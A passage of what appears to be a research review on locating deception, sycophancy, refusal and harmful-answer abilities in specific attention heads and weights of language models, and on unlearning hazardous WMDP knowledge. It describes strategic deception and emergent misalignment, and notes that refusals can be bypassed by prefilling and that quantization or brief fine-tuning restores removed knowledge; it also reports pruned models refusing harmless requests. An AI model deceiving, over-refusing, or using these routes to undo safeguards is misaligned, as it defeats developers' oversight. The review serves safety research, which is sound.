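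The author presents the numbers as worked examples and cautions that the experiment used a single random seed and small samples, and that no clinician checked the answers. On multiple-choice medical questions, copying the 17 heads increased the margin in favour of the safe answer by 8.0 points, compared with 1.5 for 17 random components. But it also increased the margin on science questions, which served as a control, by 4.3 points, compared with 0.2 for the random set. Science accuracy stayed at 100%, so the model wasn't damaged, but part of the improvement may be a general push towards correct answers.

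A reverse test showed how misleading such margins can be. Adding the bad-advice direction to the original model cut the medical margin from 25.1 to −0.2, suggesting that the model now favoured bad advice. But of its 15 written answers, 9 were still safe and 2 were unsafe, compared with 12 and 1 after adding a random direction of the same size. Merrill and Srivastava's likelihood scores could similarly overstate changes in behaviour.

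A transplant may be able to install bad advice even though the attempt to install it with one direction failed. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) transferred a fine-tuned model's processing of the whole prompt into the unmodified base model, and this was enough to produce the fine-tuned behaviour for the dispositions it studied.

The post also applies the search to sycophancy in a chat model, this time setting components to zero. The search found nine heads and three MLP slices. Removing them cut sycophantic choices on two-option questions from 97% to 78%, while the science control fell from 98% to 95%. The set accounts for only about a fifth of the behaviour.

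A check on general ability, such as the science control, can miss damage to other parts of a model's behaviour. The three heads with the largest effects passed that control, but removing them lowered agreeableness from 99% to 51%, 57% and 82%. In another test, removing 17 components to reduce sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness together raised choices associated with psychopathy from 9% to 35%. That result comes from one model in a forced-choice test, so it isn't strong evidence that the assistant became more dangerous.

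### What the counts depend on

Each of these experiments stopped adding heads for a different reason, so their counts don't measure the same thing.

| Behaviour | Model | Heads | Share of all heads | Rule that set the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lying | LLaMA-2-70b-chat | 46 | 0.9% | Leaving the head out lowered accuracy on 50 statements |
| Instructed lying | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12 | 1.2% | Lying fell to the level of ordinary mistakes |
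| Deception that pays | Four reasoning models | 8–128 | 0.8–8.3% | The deceptive sentence's probability per token halved |
| Bad medical advice | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17 | 2.2% | No remaining candidate improved the score within the science limit |

The rule can change the count a great deal. When the forum post repeated the bad-advice experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the search stopped at 5 components and the model barely improved. Loosening the limit on the science score let the search continue to 14 components. Safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model.

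*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks heads by how far each one moves the original model towards a misaligned one, and keeps the top five for every model. Five is a design choice, like Su and colleagues' fixed numbers, so it isn't evidence of how many heads the behaviour needs.

The counts aren't comparable, even though Merrill and Srivastava applied the same threshold to all four models. On new examples of the card game, the 8 heads in Llama-8B reduced the probability by 45.5%, while the 128 heads in GPT-OSS-20B reduced it by 75.4%. Some of the tenfold difference in the share of heads, from 0.8% to 8.3%, therefore reflects the larger effect in GPT-OSS-20B. For the same reason, these four models can't show whether the share rises with model size.

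Deception looks compact, because a small percentage of heads influences it far more than the same number of random heads. Even so, the sets for advantageous deception contain up to 128 heads and still leave much of the behaviour in place. If Merrill and Srivastava had required a 90% fall instead of a halving, all four of their sets would almost certainly have been larger.

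## Weapons knowledge and the ability to write harmful answers

Nobody appears to have published even a rough count of the attention heads involved in weapons knowledge, which is the central gap in the evidence on heads. Two groups have located hazardous knowledge inside language models before trying to remove it, but one ranked only MLPs and the other selected about half of the network. Researchers know more about a related ability, writing usable answers to harmful requests, which seems to depend on a tiny fraction of a model's weights.

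### The WMDP test

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the standard test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The test has four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets about 76% of the biology questions right. The goal of removing this knowledge is to lower that score to 25% without changing the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

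Multiple-choice tests are convenient because software can grade the answers and the model never has to write anything dangerous. But picking the right option from four is much easier than guiding someone through a procedure, so a high score doesn't show that a model would be useful to an attacker.

A low WMDP score is ambiguous too. The model may have lost the knowledge, it may still have it but avoid the right option, or it may no longer be able to answer multiple-choice questions. A separate test such as MMLU can reveal general damage, but WMDP can't distinguish lost knowledge from hidden knowledge. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, cite several studies in which removed knowledge came back after further training or remained in the weights.

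Since guessing alone earns 25%, a fairer estimate of what survives a removal uses only the part of the score above that level:

$$\text{share remaining} = \frac{\text{score after} - 25}{\text{score before} - 25}$$

A fall from 75% to 50%, for example, leaves half of the model's score above chance, not two-thirds.

### Locating hazardous biology in the MLPs

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each WMDP question twice, once with the right answer attached and once with a wrong answer of the same length. They estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference, using a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points between the two inputs instead of relying on one. This reduces the error where an effect levels off. They averaged the results over 50 questions and ranked the MLP layers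 by the total contribution of their incoming connections. For biology, the top five were layers 30, 14, 31, 19 and 29.

The researchers didn't rank attention heads, citing earlier evidence that MLPs are the main store of facts. But they also cite a finding that Qwen models keep a considerable share of their facts in attention, and they leave a joint ranking to future work. Their software settings already allowed separate scores for the 32 heads in each layer, so a head-by-head ranking might take little extra effort.

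The five MLP layers contain about 880 million weights, or 11% of the model, but Sadhu and colleagues report that the full procedure changed only about 3.2% of the model's weights. They trained these layers to make the right answers to hazardous questions less likely, while penalizing changes to the model's outputs on MMLU questions. They also held fixed the weights that mattered most for general questions. Finally, they enlarged very small changes so that compression wouldn't erase them.

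### Why compression can undo a removal

Developers often compress a model before they release it by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software rounds every weight to the nearest one. Sadhu and colleagues estimate that a typical weight in the relevant MLPs has to move by about 0.00084 for the change to survive this rounding. When they trained the whole model to forget, the typical weight moved by only 0.0000012, about 700 times less. An earlier paper, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), reported that 4-bit compression could bring back up to 83% of the removed knowledge.

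The table shows their main results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on hazardous biology. Gradient ascent trains a model to give the right answers a lower probability. NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a more conservative way to do this, which treats those answers as responses to avoid and keeps the original model as a reference.

| Method | Biology, full precision (%) | Biology, 4-bit (%) | MMLU (%) |
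|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3 | – | 60.3 |
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| Gradient ascent on three MLP layers | 54.7 | 57.3 | 48.3 |
| NPO | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| Circuit method | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 |

Less of the knowledge returned than the rounding argument predicts. If compression had cancelled nearly all the changes from gradient ascent, the biology score should have gone back to about 76%, but it rose only from 26% to 31%. This is probably because a tiny change can push a weight that is very close to a rounding boundary across it, which moves the weight a full step. If one weight in 700 does this, that is still more than 11 million weights across the model.

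Compression weakened some removals more in Qwen-3-8B, a model from Alibaba. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, lowered the model's cybersecurity score from 53.7% to 27.0%, and compression then raised it to 40.3%, about halfway back to the original.

The circuit method did better in this respect. Its scores on hazardous questions fell slightly further under compression in every subject and in both models. It is less clear whether the method is better overall, because NPO did almost as well on Llama's biology knowledge. The paper also gives two conflicting results for SimNPO on the same task. In the main results, the biology score is 25.0% and MMLU falls to 29.5%, which would mean SimNPO had ruined the model. In an appendix, the biology score is 24.3%, rising only to 24.7% after compression, and MMLU is still 55.3%. If the appendix is right, SimNPO clearly beat the circuit method.

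The differences are also small for a test of this size. Sadhu and colleagues describe an evaluation on 100 hazardous questions, although scores such as 76.3% imply that there were more. Even with 300 questions, the circuit method's drop from 43.0% to 39.0% under compression would be a difference of only 12 answers.

Much of the knowledge survived the circuit method and compression. Llama kept about 27% of its above-chance biology score. Qwen-3-8B kept about 60%, with its raw score falling from 80.3% to 58.1%.

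To check whether the location mattered, Sadhu and colleagues repeated the procedure with a random circuit of the same size. At full precision, the biology score fell to 50.0%, about four-fifths of the drop with the located circuit. But the random circuit damaged other knowledge far more, lowering MMLU to 47.0%, compared with 57.3% with the located one. In this experiment, knowing the location mainly helped to protect the rest of the model. The researchers tried only one random circuit, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

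They also repeated the attribution on the altered model, to see whether the connections themselves had changed or only the answers. If $s_e$ is the score of connection $e$ before the removal and $s'_e$ its score afterwards, their measure is

$$\text{CAD} = \frac{\sum_e |s_e - s'_e|}{\sum_e |s_e|}$$

A value of 0 means the circuit works as before. The circuit method scored 1.14, but SimNPO scored 1.43, so general damage can also produce a high value. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge this and combine the measure with a check on activity outside the circuit. Neither tests whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

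*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also survives compression but leaves the weights unchanged. The system compares each question with the topics that the model should avoid. If the match is close enough, it rotates the residual stream at one early layer away from that topic. This works in 4-bit and 8-bit models because the system calculates the rotation from the compressed model. Turani and colleagues state that the forgotten content stays in the parameters, and they intend the method for companies that keep their weights private. Anyone who had the weights could run the model without the rotation.

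### A search that included attention

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, looked for hazardous knowledge in attention as well as in MLPs. They treated each head's query, key and value matrices as separate nodes, alongside the MLPs, and searched for two circuits in Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. One circuit supports the model's answers to WMDP questions, and the other supports a task the model should keep, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

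They used noising and denoising together to work out how the nodes depend on one another. Some nodes need all of their inputs (AND gates), while others need only one (OR gates). They then used a logic solver to search for a set of nodes that, if changed, would break the hazardous circuit but leave the other one intact.

Suppose a model can produce a hazardous answer using either node A or node B, but needs both B and C to judge sentiment. An engineer has to disable both A and B to block the answer, but disabling B also breaks the sentiment task. Chen and colleagues would call A a forget node, C a retain node and B a conflict node. They train forget nodes solely to produce harmless replies, and conflict nodes to do so while preserving the other task.

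Conflict nodes were more common than forget nodes. When cybersecurity was the knowledge to remove and sentiment was the task to keep, 44.2% of nodes were conflict nodes and 3.7% were forget nodes. When the task to keep was about pronouns instead, 32.3% were conflict nodes and 15.7% were forget nodes.

Those pairs both add up to about 48%, as do the pairs for the two other tasks. In this kind of search, the researcher chooses how sparse a circuit should be, so the 48% probably reflects that choice rather than how widely the knowledge is spread. The figures for biology and cybersecurity are also almost identical, which suggests that the search mostly found parts of the model that help to answer any such question.

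| Zephyr-7B | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP score before removal (%) | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| WMDP score after removal (%) | 25.6–30.3 | 28.7–41.4 |
| Average on unrelated tests before removal (%) | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Average on unrelated tests after removal (%) | 38.8–45.8 | 45.6–49.9 |
| Weights changed (%) | 58 | 56 |

The ranges cover the four tasks that Chen and colleagues tried to keep. Other methods in their comparison generally did more damage, but this damage is still severe. When the task to keep was sentiment, the model scored 23.9% on MMLU, slightly below chance, after the cybersecurity removal. Its cybersecurity score of 26.7% is therefore not evidence that it lost knowledge of cybersecurity in particular.

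Chen and colleagues report that MLPs make up the largest share of the selected nodes and that conflicts occur in nearly every MLP. They don't say how many heads the circuits include, but because the circuits cover half of the network, that count would be weak evidence about concentration anyway.

To get a useful count of heads, researchers would have to patch or ablate individual heads on WMDP questions, with harmless biology questions in the same format as a control. Without that control, the count could include heads that only help the model choose between options A, B, C and D.

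### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Removing knowledge from a model and changing what it writes may require different methods. Atil and colleagues applied an objective designed for hazardous knowledge to toxic language, and it reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. A method that targeted a separate toxicity direction at each of nine layers reduced it by 6–24%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the toxicity directions from most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so a single direction wouldn't cover the whole network.

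To write a usable answer to a harmful request, a model needs the relevant knowledge and the ability to turn it into instructions. Orgad and colleagues looked for individual weights that support such answers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They collected harmful requests with complete answers and scored every weight on each example $x$:

$$I(W_{ij}, x) = W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

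Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss, which rises as the model gives the harmful answer a lower probability. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I$. Removing a weight with a score of −0.02 would therefore raise the loss by about 0.02, so the weight supports the harmful answer. A weight with a positive score works against the answer, so the researchers did not remove it.

They averaged the scores over 412 harmful examples, then scored the weights again on 412 harmless instructions. For the harmless set they ignored the sign, because a weight with a strong effect in either direction may be worth protecting. The set to remove was

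$$S = S_{\text{harmful}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{harmless}}(p)$$

They took the fraction $q$ of weights that most supported harmful answers and left out any that were also in the top fraction $p$ for harmless instructions. They chose $p$ and $q$ on separate examples, aiming for few harmful answers and little loss of accuracy on trivia questions. This left 0.0005–0.001% of each model's weights, which they set to zero.

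A classifier then rated each response from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and relevant its information was. Refusing more often would also lower a model's rating, so Orgad and colleagues ran tests with refusals bypassed. When they allowed trivia accuracy to fall by up to 5 percentage points, pruning reduced the rating by 82% in the Llama model and by 95% and 91% in the two Qwen models.

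Those figures come from the same requests used to choose the weights. On a separate set of requests, in the most demanding test, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Across a wider range of tests, the reduction varied from about 32% to more than 99%. The weights clearly matter a lot, but some of the models could still produce harmful answers without them.

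The effect depended on which weights Orgad and colleagues removed. As a control, they removed random weights of similar size, with the same number from each matrix, and almost nothing changed. Removing the weights that ranked just below the selected ones reduced harmful answers, but by less than removing the selected ones did.

They also tested whether different kinds of harm depend on the same weights. For example, they used requests for malware to select weights, excluding requests that also involved a second kind of harm. They then pruned those weights and tested the model on the second kind. Pruning the malware weights also reduced hate speech, sexual content and instructions for physical harm, and most other combinations had similar results. Facts about malware don't help anyone write hate speech, so the shared weights probably don't store such facts. These weights may support something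 more general, such as complying with requests that the model has learned to refuse.

That would also explain a side effect on harmless financial questions, which are close in subject to requests that models refuse, such as help with insider trading. The pruned Llama model refused 70.1% of these harmless questions, compared with 2.3% before pruning. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered most of them, but it began to apologise in 73.0% of cases.

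### What the pruned models still knew

The pruned models kept much of their ability to recognise and explain harm. All figures in this table except those in the last row come from tests with refusals bypassed.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-14B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-answer rating (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognised (%) | 99 | 100 | 99 | 90 |
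| Harmless requests labelled harmful (%) | 2 | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Requests for explanations refused (%) | 50 | 100 | 1 | 99 |

The pruned Llama model labelled almost a third of harmless requests as harmful, so it recognised harm less well than its perfect score on harmful requests suggests. In ordinary use, both models refused nearly every request to explain why something was dangerous, so they would be little help to a content moderator. A practical system would have to avoid these excessive refusals.

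Orgad and colleagues repeated the weight selection for refusing, explaining and recognising harm. Any two of the resulting sets shared less than 3.3% of their combined weights. But the sets weren't equally easy to remove. In Llama, the researchers found no way to remove recognition of harm without damaging trivia accuracy and the coherence of the model's writing.

The further training that largely restored the pruned models' harmful answers used only 30 examples, too few to teach the facts needed for a wide range of new requests. This strengthens the case that much of the knowledge had survived. But the recovery was incomplete. When another language model rated how useful the answers would be to a malicious user, the retrained pruned models scored lower than unpruned models with the same training. Some answers had numbered steps and the right vocabulary but no usable content.

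This evidence for surviving knowledge is indirect. Orgad and colleagues measured general knowledge with several benchmarks, but not WMDP. Running WMDP before and after pruning would show much more directly whether pruning affects hazardous knowledge.

Ordinary factual knowledge was much harder to remove on its own. In a control experiment, Orgad and colleagues used 1,000 trivia questions to find the weights that most supported correct answers, then removed more and more of them. In all three models, harmful answers declined roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy. When they had removed the weights that most supported harmful answers, those answers fell steeply while trivia accuracy changed little.

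Some of this asymmetry is expected. Harmful answers rely on facts, so damaging factual recall should also damage them, while answering trivia doesn't require willingness to help with a crime. The experiment also targeted facts in general, and a narrower set, such as facts about dangerous pathogens, might be easier to isolate. Still, the experiment gives little reason to hope that weapons knowledge is as compact as the ability to write harmful answers.

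### The role of alignment training

Harmful answers seem to become separable during alignment training, when developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests and to prefer better responses. Orgad and colleagues studied this in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public versions from successive stages of training. The model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns to favour the better of two answers (direct preference optimisation), and finally undergoes reinforcement learning.

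The table shows how far pruning could reduce harmful answers at each stage when refusals were bypassed, under two limits on the loss of trivia accuracy.

| OLMo-3-7B after | Reduction, 5-point limit (%) | Reduction, 10-point limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 83.1 | 94.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.8 | 95.6 |

A loss of 10 points is substantial for models that originally answered only about 44% of the trivia questions correctly, but the large increase after preference optimisation appears with either limit. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, reached only 12.2% with the 5-point limit and 39.7% with the 10-point limit. Larger Qwen models also showed clearer separation.

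Orgad and colleagues caution that they didn't control the training, so they can't say whether preference optimisation itself caused the change. If alignment training in general is responsible, this kind of pruning would work poorly on a base model, which hasn't had such training. A developer would then need another method to remove a base model's ability to write harmful answers before releasing it.

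### Pruning before bad training

The same approach also reduced emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on bad advice about a narrow subject. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports. They used these models' answers to select weights, then set those weights to zero in the original model and fine-tuned it on the same kind of advice.

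They counted a response as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, misaligned and unrelated to the training topic. The pruned models produced fewer such responses, though they still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on. In most cases, pruning weights selected with one kind of bad advice also reduced emergent misalignment when the model was trained on another kind.

Pruning random weights had no such effect, and neither did pruning the weights that supported harmful answers. Emergent misalignment and compliance with harmful requests therefore seem to depend on different weights, even though both can produce dangerous text. The pruning has to be done before the bad training, whereas copying 17 heads was an attempt to repair a model afterwards. Pruning also leaves the narrow harmful behaviour intact.

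### Few weights but possibly every head

The weights that support harmful answers are few but spread across many layers. Orgad and colleagues removed only the selected weights within a range of consecutive layers and compared the effect with that of removing the whole set. For refusal, a range of five to seven layers, or 11–16% of each model's layers, reproduced the full effect. For harmful answers, it took 16 of Llama's 32 layers, and no range covering half of the layers was enough in either Qwen model. In Llama, the best eight-layer range they found lowered the harmful-answer rating from 0.67 to 0.61, while removing the whole set lowered it to 0.35.

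The comparison with refusal isn't entirely fair because the refusal weights came from a different selection method, which picks about 2,600 times as many weights. A few layers of the refusal set contain far more weights than the entire set for harmful answers, so refusal might look less concentrated if the two sets were the same size. The finding that harmful answers depend on many layers doesn't rely on this comparison.

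A mechanism can therefore look very small when researchers count weights and very large when they count heads. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, so 0.001% of them is about 80,000. Each head has about 1.05 million weights in its query and output matrices (4,096 × 128 in each), not counting the key and value matrices, which it shares with three other heads. All 80,000 weights would fit into less than 8% of a single head.

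If the 80,000 weights were spread evenly across all the attention and MLP matrices in the model's 32 layers, about 65,000 would be in MLPs. Roughly 12,000 would be in the query and output matrices of the 1,024 heads, or about 12 per head. A count of the heads involved in the mechanism would therefore include all 1,024, but ablating any one of them would disable about a million weights, of which only about 12 belong to the mechanism.

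The real distribution is probably less even, and the published analysis doesn't report how the selected weights are split between attention and MLPs. Orgad and colleagues scored both, and they needed a count for every matrix to build their random control, so the split should be easy to recover. Anyone who reran their released code could calculate it and see how many heads contain selected weights.

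The closest existing evidence is Ganguli and Moraffah's finding that harmful text comes mainly from MLPs in late layers. If most of the selected weights are also in MLPs, ablating heads might only hide the ability to write harmful answers, just as it can hide facts about people that MLPs still store.

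## Whether abstract concepts and larger models are more spread out

So far, there is only weak evidence that abstract behaviours take up more of a network than concrete concepts do, or that everything spreads out further as models grow. Reversing five heads was enough to stop Gemma-2-2B from answering in French, whereas the weights behind harmful answers extend over half or more of the layers in all three models that Orgad and colleagues searched. This contrast hints at the first idea, and perhaps the second. Both matter for safety because developers mostly want to remove abstract behaviours, and their most capable models are large.

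### Head sets from "tabby cat" to deception

This table lists reported head sets, roughly from concrete to abstract.

| Concept | Model | Heads | Share of all heads | How researchers set the number | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image label | ViT-B/32 | 3 | 2.1% | By eye, from plots | Accuracy on the label fell to 0% |
| "Dog", "San Francisco", "yelling" | Gemma-2-2B | 5 each | 2.4% | By eye | Sample conversations only |
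| French as output language | Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 2.4% | By eye | French answers fell from 85% to 2% |
| Reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5 | 0.5% | By eye | Maths score rose from 84.6% to 85.4% |
| Reasoning | Gemma-7B | 5 | 1.1% | By eye | Maths score rose from 54.4% to 56.7% |
| Refusal | Llama-2-7B-chat | 10 | 1.0% | By eye | Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 71% |
| Refusal | Gemma-7B-it | 10 | 2.2% | By eye | Compliance rose from 8% to 84% |
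| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9, plus 3 MLP slices | 1.1% | No other candidate helped within a limit on side effects | Sycophantic choices fell from 97% to 78% |
| Instructed lying | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12 | 1.2% | Lying fell to the level of ordinary mistakes | Same as the rule |
| Instructed lying | LLaMA-2-70b-chat | 46 | 0.9% | Leaving the head out lowered accuracy | Correct answers rose from 4% to 83% |
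| Deception that pays | Four reasoning models | 8–128 | 0.8–8.3% | A deceptive sentence's probability per token halved | Probability fell by 46–75% on new examples |

The number of heads tends to rise with abstractness. Image labels and single words involve three to five heads, refusal involves ten, instructed lying 12 or 46, and deception that brings an advantage up to 128. The share of a model's heads shows no such pattern. "Dog" takes up 2.4% of the heads in Gemma-2-2B, while reasoning takes up 0.5% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and lying takes up 0.9% in LLaMA-2-70b-chat. The abstract behaviours were mostly studied in bigger models, which have more heads.

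Abstract behaviours may still need more heads because they involve more steps. Huan and colleagues found that in instructed lying, information about the subject of the question moves to the formatting tokens before the answer around layer 10, the instruction to lie reaches those tokens shortly afterwards, and the result moves to the last token around layer 13. Each of these transfers needs at least one head. A concept such as "dog", which a head can write in a single step, could need fewer. If so, the number of heads depends on how many pieces of information a behaviour combines, and a concrete task with many steps would need as many heads as an abstract one.

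### Why the methods could produce the same pattern

Every concrete concept in the table comes from Su and colleagues, who chose the number of heads by looking at plots. The sets of more than ten heads all come from researchers who chose the number based on an effect on the model's output. The table therefore can't show whether those sets are larger because the concepts are abstract or because the method was different. If someone had kept adding "dog" heads until the model was only half as likely to mention dogs, that set might also have included dozens of heads.

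Su and colleagues use the same method throughout, but the differences they find are small. They attribute both "dog" and reasoning to five heads, although reasoning is far more abstract. They attribute refusal to ten heads in each of three chat models, which have between 448 and 1,024 heads in total, though the captions of two refusal heatmaps give the number as five.

The interventions also differ in strength, and a stronger one can make up for a smaller set of heads. Zeroing a head subtracts its output once, and reversing it, as with "French", subtracts it twice. For refusal in Llama-2-7B-chat, Su and colleagues subtracted each head's output 2.7 times. At that strength, ten heads have as much direct effect as zeroing 27 heads with outputs of the same size. Huan and colleagues only zeroed their 12 lying heads, so comparing the ten refusal heads with the 12 lying heads means very little.

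Su and colleagues could have made a better comparison. They took their sparse-autoencoder directions for "dog" and "yelling" from a labelled collection that also includes "bravery" and "humor". Testing these abstract concepts in the same model with the same method would have isolated the effect of abstractness fairly well, but they left them out because their effects are hard to judge even qualitatively. Any study of this kind will face that difficulty, because someone has to decide whether a reply has become less brave, whereas software can detect whether it is in French.

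### Syntax and personality traits

The August 2026 forum post on bad medical advice compares a concrete property of text with abstract ones in the same chat model. It uses probes trained at every layer to recognise parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and other probes trained to detect whether a system prompt had switched on sycophancy, agreeableness or risk-seeking. The probes recognised parts of speech best at layer 2 of 28. They detected sycophancy prompts best at layer 21, and prompts for the other two traits best at layer 20.

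To find out which layers the traits depend on, the author compressed one layer at a time to 2 bits per weight, which damages it severely. Compressing early and middle layers damaged the traits most, but most of this damage was general, because scores on a control test of elementary science also fell. Agreeableness and risk-seeking did not lose more than the control at any layer, but sycophancy did at two places. Compressing layer 19 cut sycophantic choices from 97% to 55%, a loss of 42 points compared with 17 for the control. Compressing only the MLP in layer 18 cut them to 44%, a loss of 53 points compared with 25 for the control.

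The author also removed whole attention or MLP blocks and subtracted the damage to the control. Removing attention in layer 14 had an excess effect of 25 points, and removing it in layer 12 had an excess effect of 9, even though the probe detected sycophancy best several layers later. The author guesses that instruction training added the assistant's personality on top of the model's existing processing, and that the late layers only show the result.

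Sycophancy looks spread out in this model. No single head in layer 19 or slice of the layer-18 MLP changed it by more than 3 points. The author divided each MLP into eight slices, so their separate effects add up to at most 24 points, less than half the effect of compressing the whole MLP. This gap could be explained by slices partly replacing one another, but compression also adds noise that removing a slice doesn't.

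But the experiment doesn't show that syntax is less spread out, because the author never counted the heads or slices that syntax needs. A probe's best layer shows where a property is easiest to read, and a property can be easy to read at layer 2 whether one head or fifty put it there. The author also used different kinds of scores, measuring how accurately a probe could label words for syntax and which of two answers the model chose for traits. The trait probes had an easy task, since they only had to tell two system prompts apart, and they may have partly detected the wording of the prompt.

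The comparison gives a practical reason to treat abstract behaviours differently. An engineer who used the probes to choose where to intervene would have picked layers 20 and 21, but the largest effects on sycophancy came from layers 12 to 19.

### Deception in models of four sizes

Merrill and Srivastava applied one method and one threshold to four models, so their head sets are the best available evidence on the effect of model size. They doubled the number of heads at each step, so where they report 32 heads, the smallest sufficient set in that ranking could have anywhere from 17 to 32.

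| Model | Total heads | Reported set | Possible range | Deceptive responses with a commitment sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 784 | 32 (4.1%) | 2.2–4.1% | 58.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 1,024 | 8 (0.8%) | 0.5–0.8% | 40.6% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 1,920 | 64 (3.3%) | 1.7–3.3% | 26.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,536 | 128 (8.3%) | 4.2–8.3% | 16.0% |

The share of attention heads in the reported set doesn't track model size. The number of heads in the set tracks it more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.8, but four models in random order would have a correlation at least that high one time in six. Model family seems to matter more. Qwen-7B and Llama-8B are almost the same size, yet the reported set is four times as large in Qwen-7B.

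GPT-OSS-20B is also hard to rank by size. It uses only about 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, so it does the least computation per token of the four models, and it has fewer heads than Qwen-14B. If it is excluded, the smallest of the remaining three models has the largest share.

The last column falls steadily with model size. If larger models rarely turn to deception in a single sentence, their deception may be spread over many sentences, and counting heads at one sentence would miss it. The trend is fragile, though, because it does not hold in the card game, which supplied the examples for choosing the heads. The figures there were 44.4%, 38.6%, 26.1% and 39.1%, so GPT-OSS-20B was about the same as Llama-8B.

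The two studies of instructed lying can't provide the missing evidence because they used different methods. Huan and colleagues zeroed heads, while Campbell and colleagues patched them, so their similar shares of 1.2% and 0.9% aren't directly comparable.

### Harmful answers in larger models

Orgad and colleagues come closest to a controlled test of model size, because they pruned four chat models from one family, Qwen2.5. They measured separability, meaning how far pruning could reduce harmful answers without lowering accuracy on trivia questions.

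Pruning couldn't separate the two abilities in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and separating them in the 7-billion model significantly reduced accuracy. The results were best in the 14-billion and 32-billion models, where pruning cut the harmful-answer rating by 96.3% and 94.0% respectively, with at most 5 points of trivia accuracy lost. Separability therefore improved up to 14 billion parameters and then levelled off.

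Some of this improvement may come from better refusals. In these tests, Orgad and colleagues supplied the opening words of a compliant answer and let the model continue, which is called prefilling. A model can still refuse partway through, and the unpruned 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did so, or at least added a warning, for 87% of the requests. Testing with prefilling alone can greatly overstate what pruning achieves. In OLMo-3-7B after supervised fine-tuning, pruning reduced harmful answers by 82.4% under prefilling but by only 38.5% when Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal. Pruning still worked well with refusal disabled in the two larger Qwen models, but they don't report this test for the two smaller ones, so it is unclear how much of the improvement with size reflects the ability to write harmful answers rather than refusals.

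The 32-billion model also did worse than the 14-billion one in some other tests. After further training on harmless instructions, which tends to weaken refusals, the pruned 14-billion model's harmful-answer rating was 59.4% lower than that of an unpruned model with the same training. The pruned 32-billion model's rating was only 31.8% lower.

Greater separability doesn't imply less spread. A mechanism that involves every layer could still be easy to remove if nothing else used the same weights, and one confined to a single head could be impossible to remove safely if that head also did something essential. The mechanisms behind harmful answers in the larger Qwen models seem to be both separable and widely spread.

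Whether spread grows with model size can also depend on whether it is measured as a count or as a share of the model. The smallest run of layers that reproduced the full effect of removing refusal was 6 of 48 layers (12%) in the 14-billion-parameter model and 7 of 64 (11%) in the 32-billion-parameter model. The weights for harmful answers followed the same pattern. The best settings used the top 0.001% of weights in the smaller model, or about 140,000, and the top 0.0007% in the larger one, or about 224,000. Finding and changing every one of these weights is therefore a bigger task in the larger model, even though they make up a smaller share of it.

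Orgad and colleagues found that larger models are easier to edit without general damage, but they suggest that different harmful abilities also share more of the same mechanisms as models grow. An edit aimed at malware would then be more likely to affect everything else the model has learned to treat as harmful.

### Why size could push either way

Suppose one head in a small model carries both the instruction to lie and the information that a passage is a quotation. A larger model with four times as many heads could use a separate head for each. The instruction to lie would still depend on one head, but an engineer could now remove that head without affecting quotations. Alternatively, four heads in the larger model could each carry the instruction, and the engineer would have to find all four to remove it.

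These possibilities correspond to different values of $\alpha$ in a simple scaling rule, where $N$ is the number of heads a behaviour needs and $H$ is the model's total:

$$N \propto H^{\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0, the behaviour needs the same number of heads at every model size, so its share of the heads shrinks as models grow. If $\alpha$ is 1, the share stays constant, and if $\alpha$ is above 1, it grows.

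The two Qwen models in the deception study give an estimate of 0.77, because the reported set doubled while the total number of heads grew 2.45 times. But each set is known only to the nearest doubling, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 1.5, which is consistent with a fixed number of heads, a constant share or a growing share. The two models also had different starting points, because DeepSeek built the smaller one from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics.

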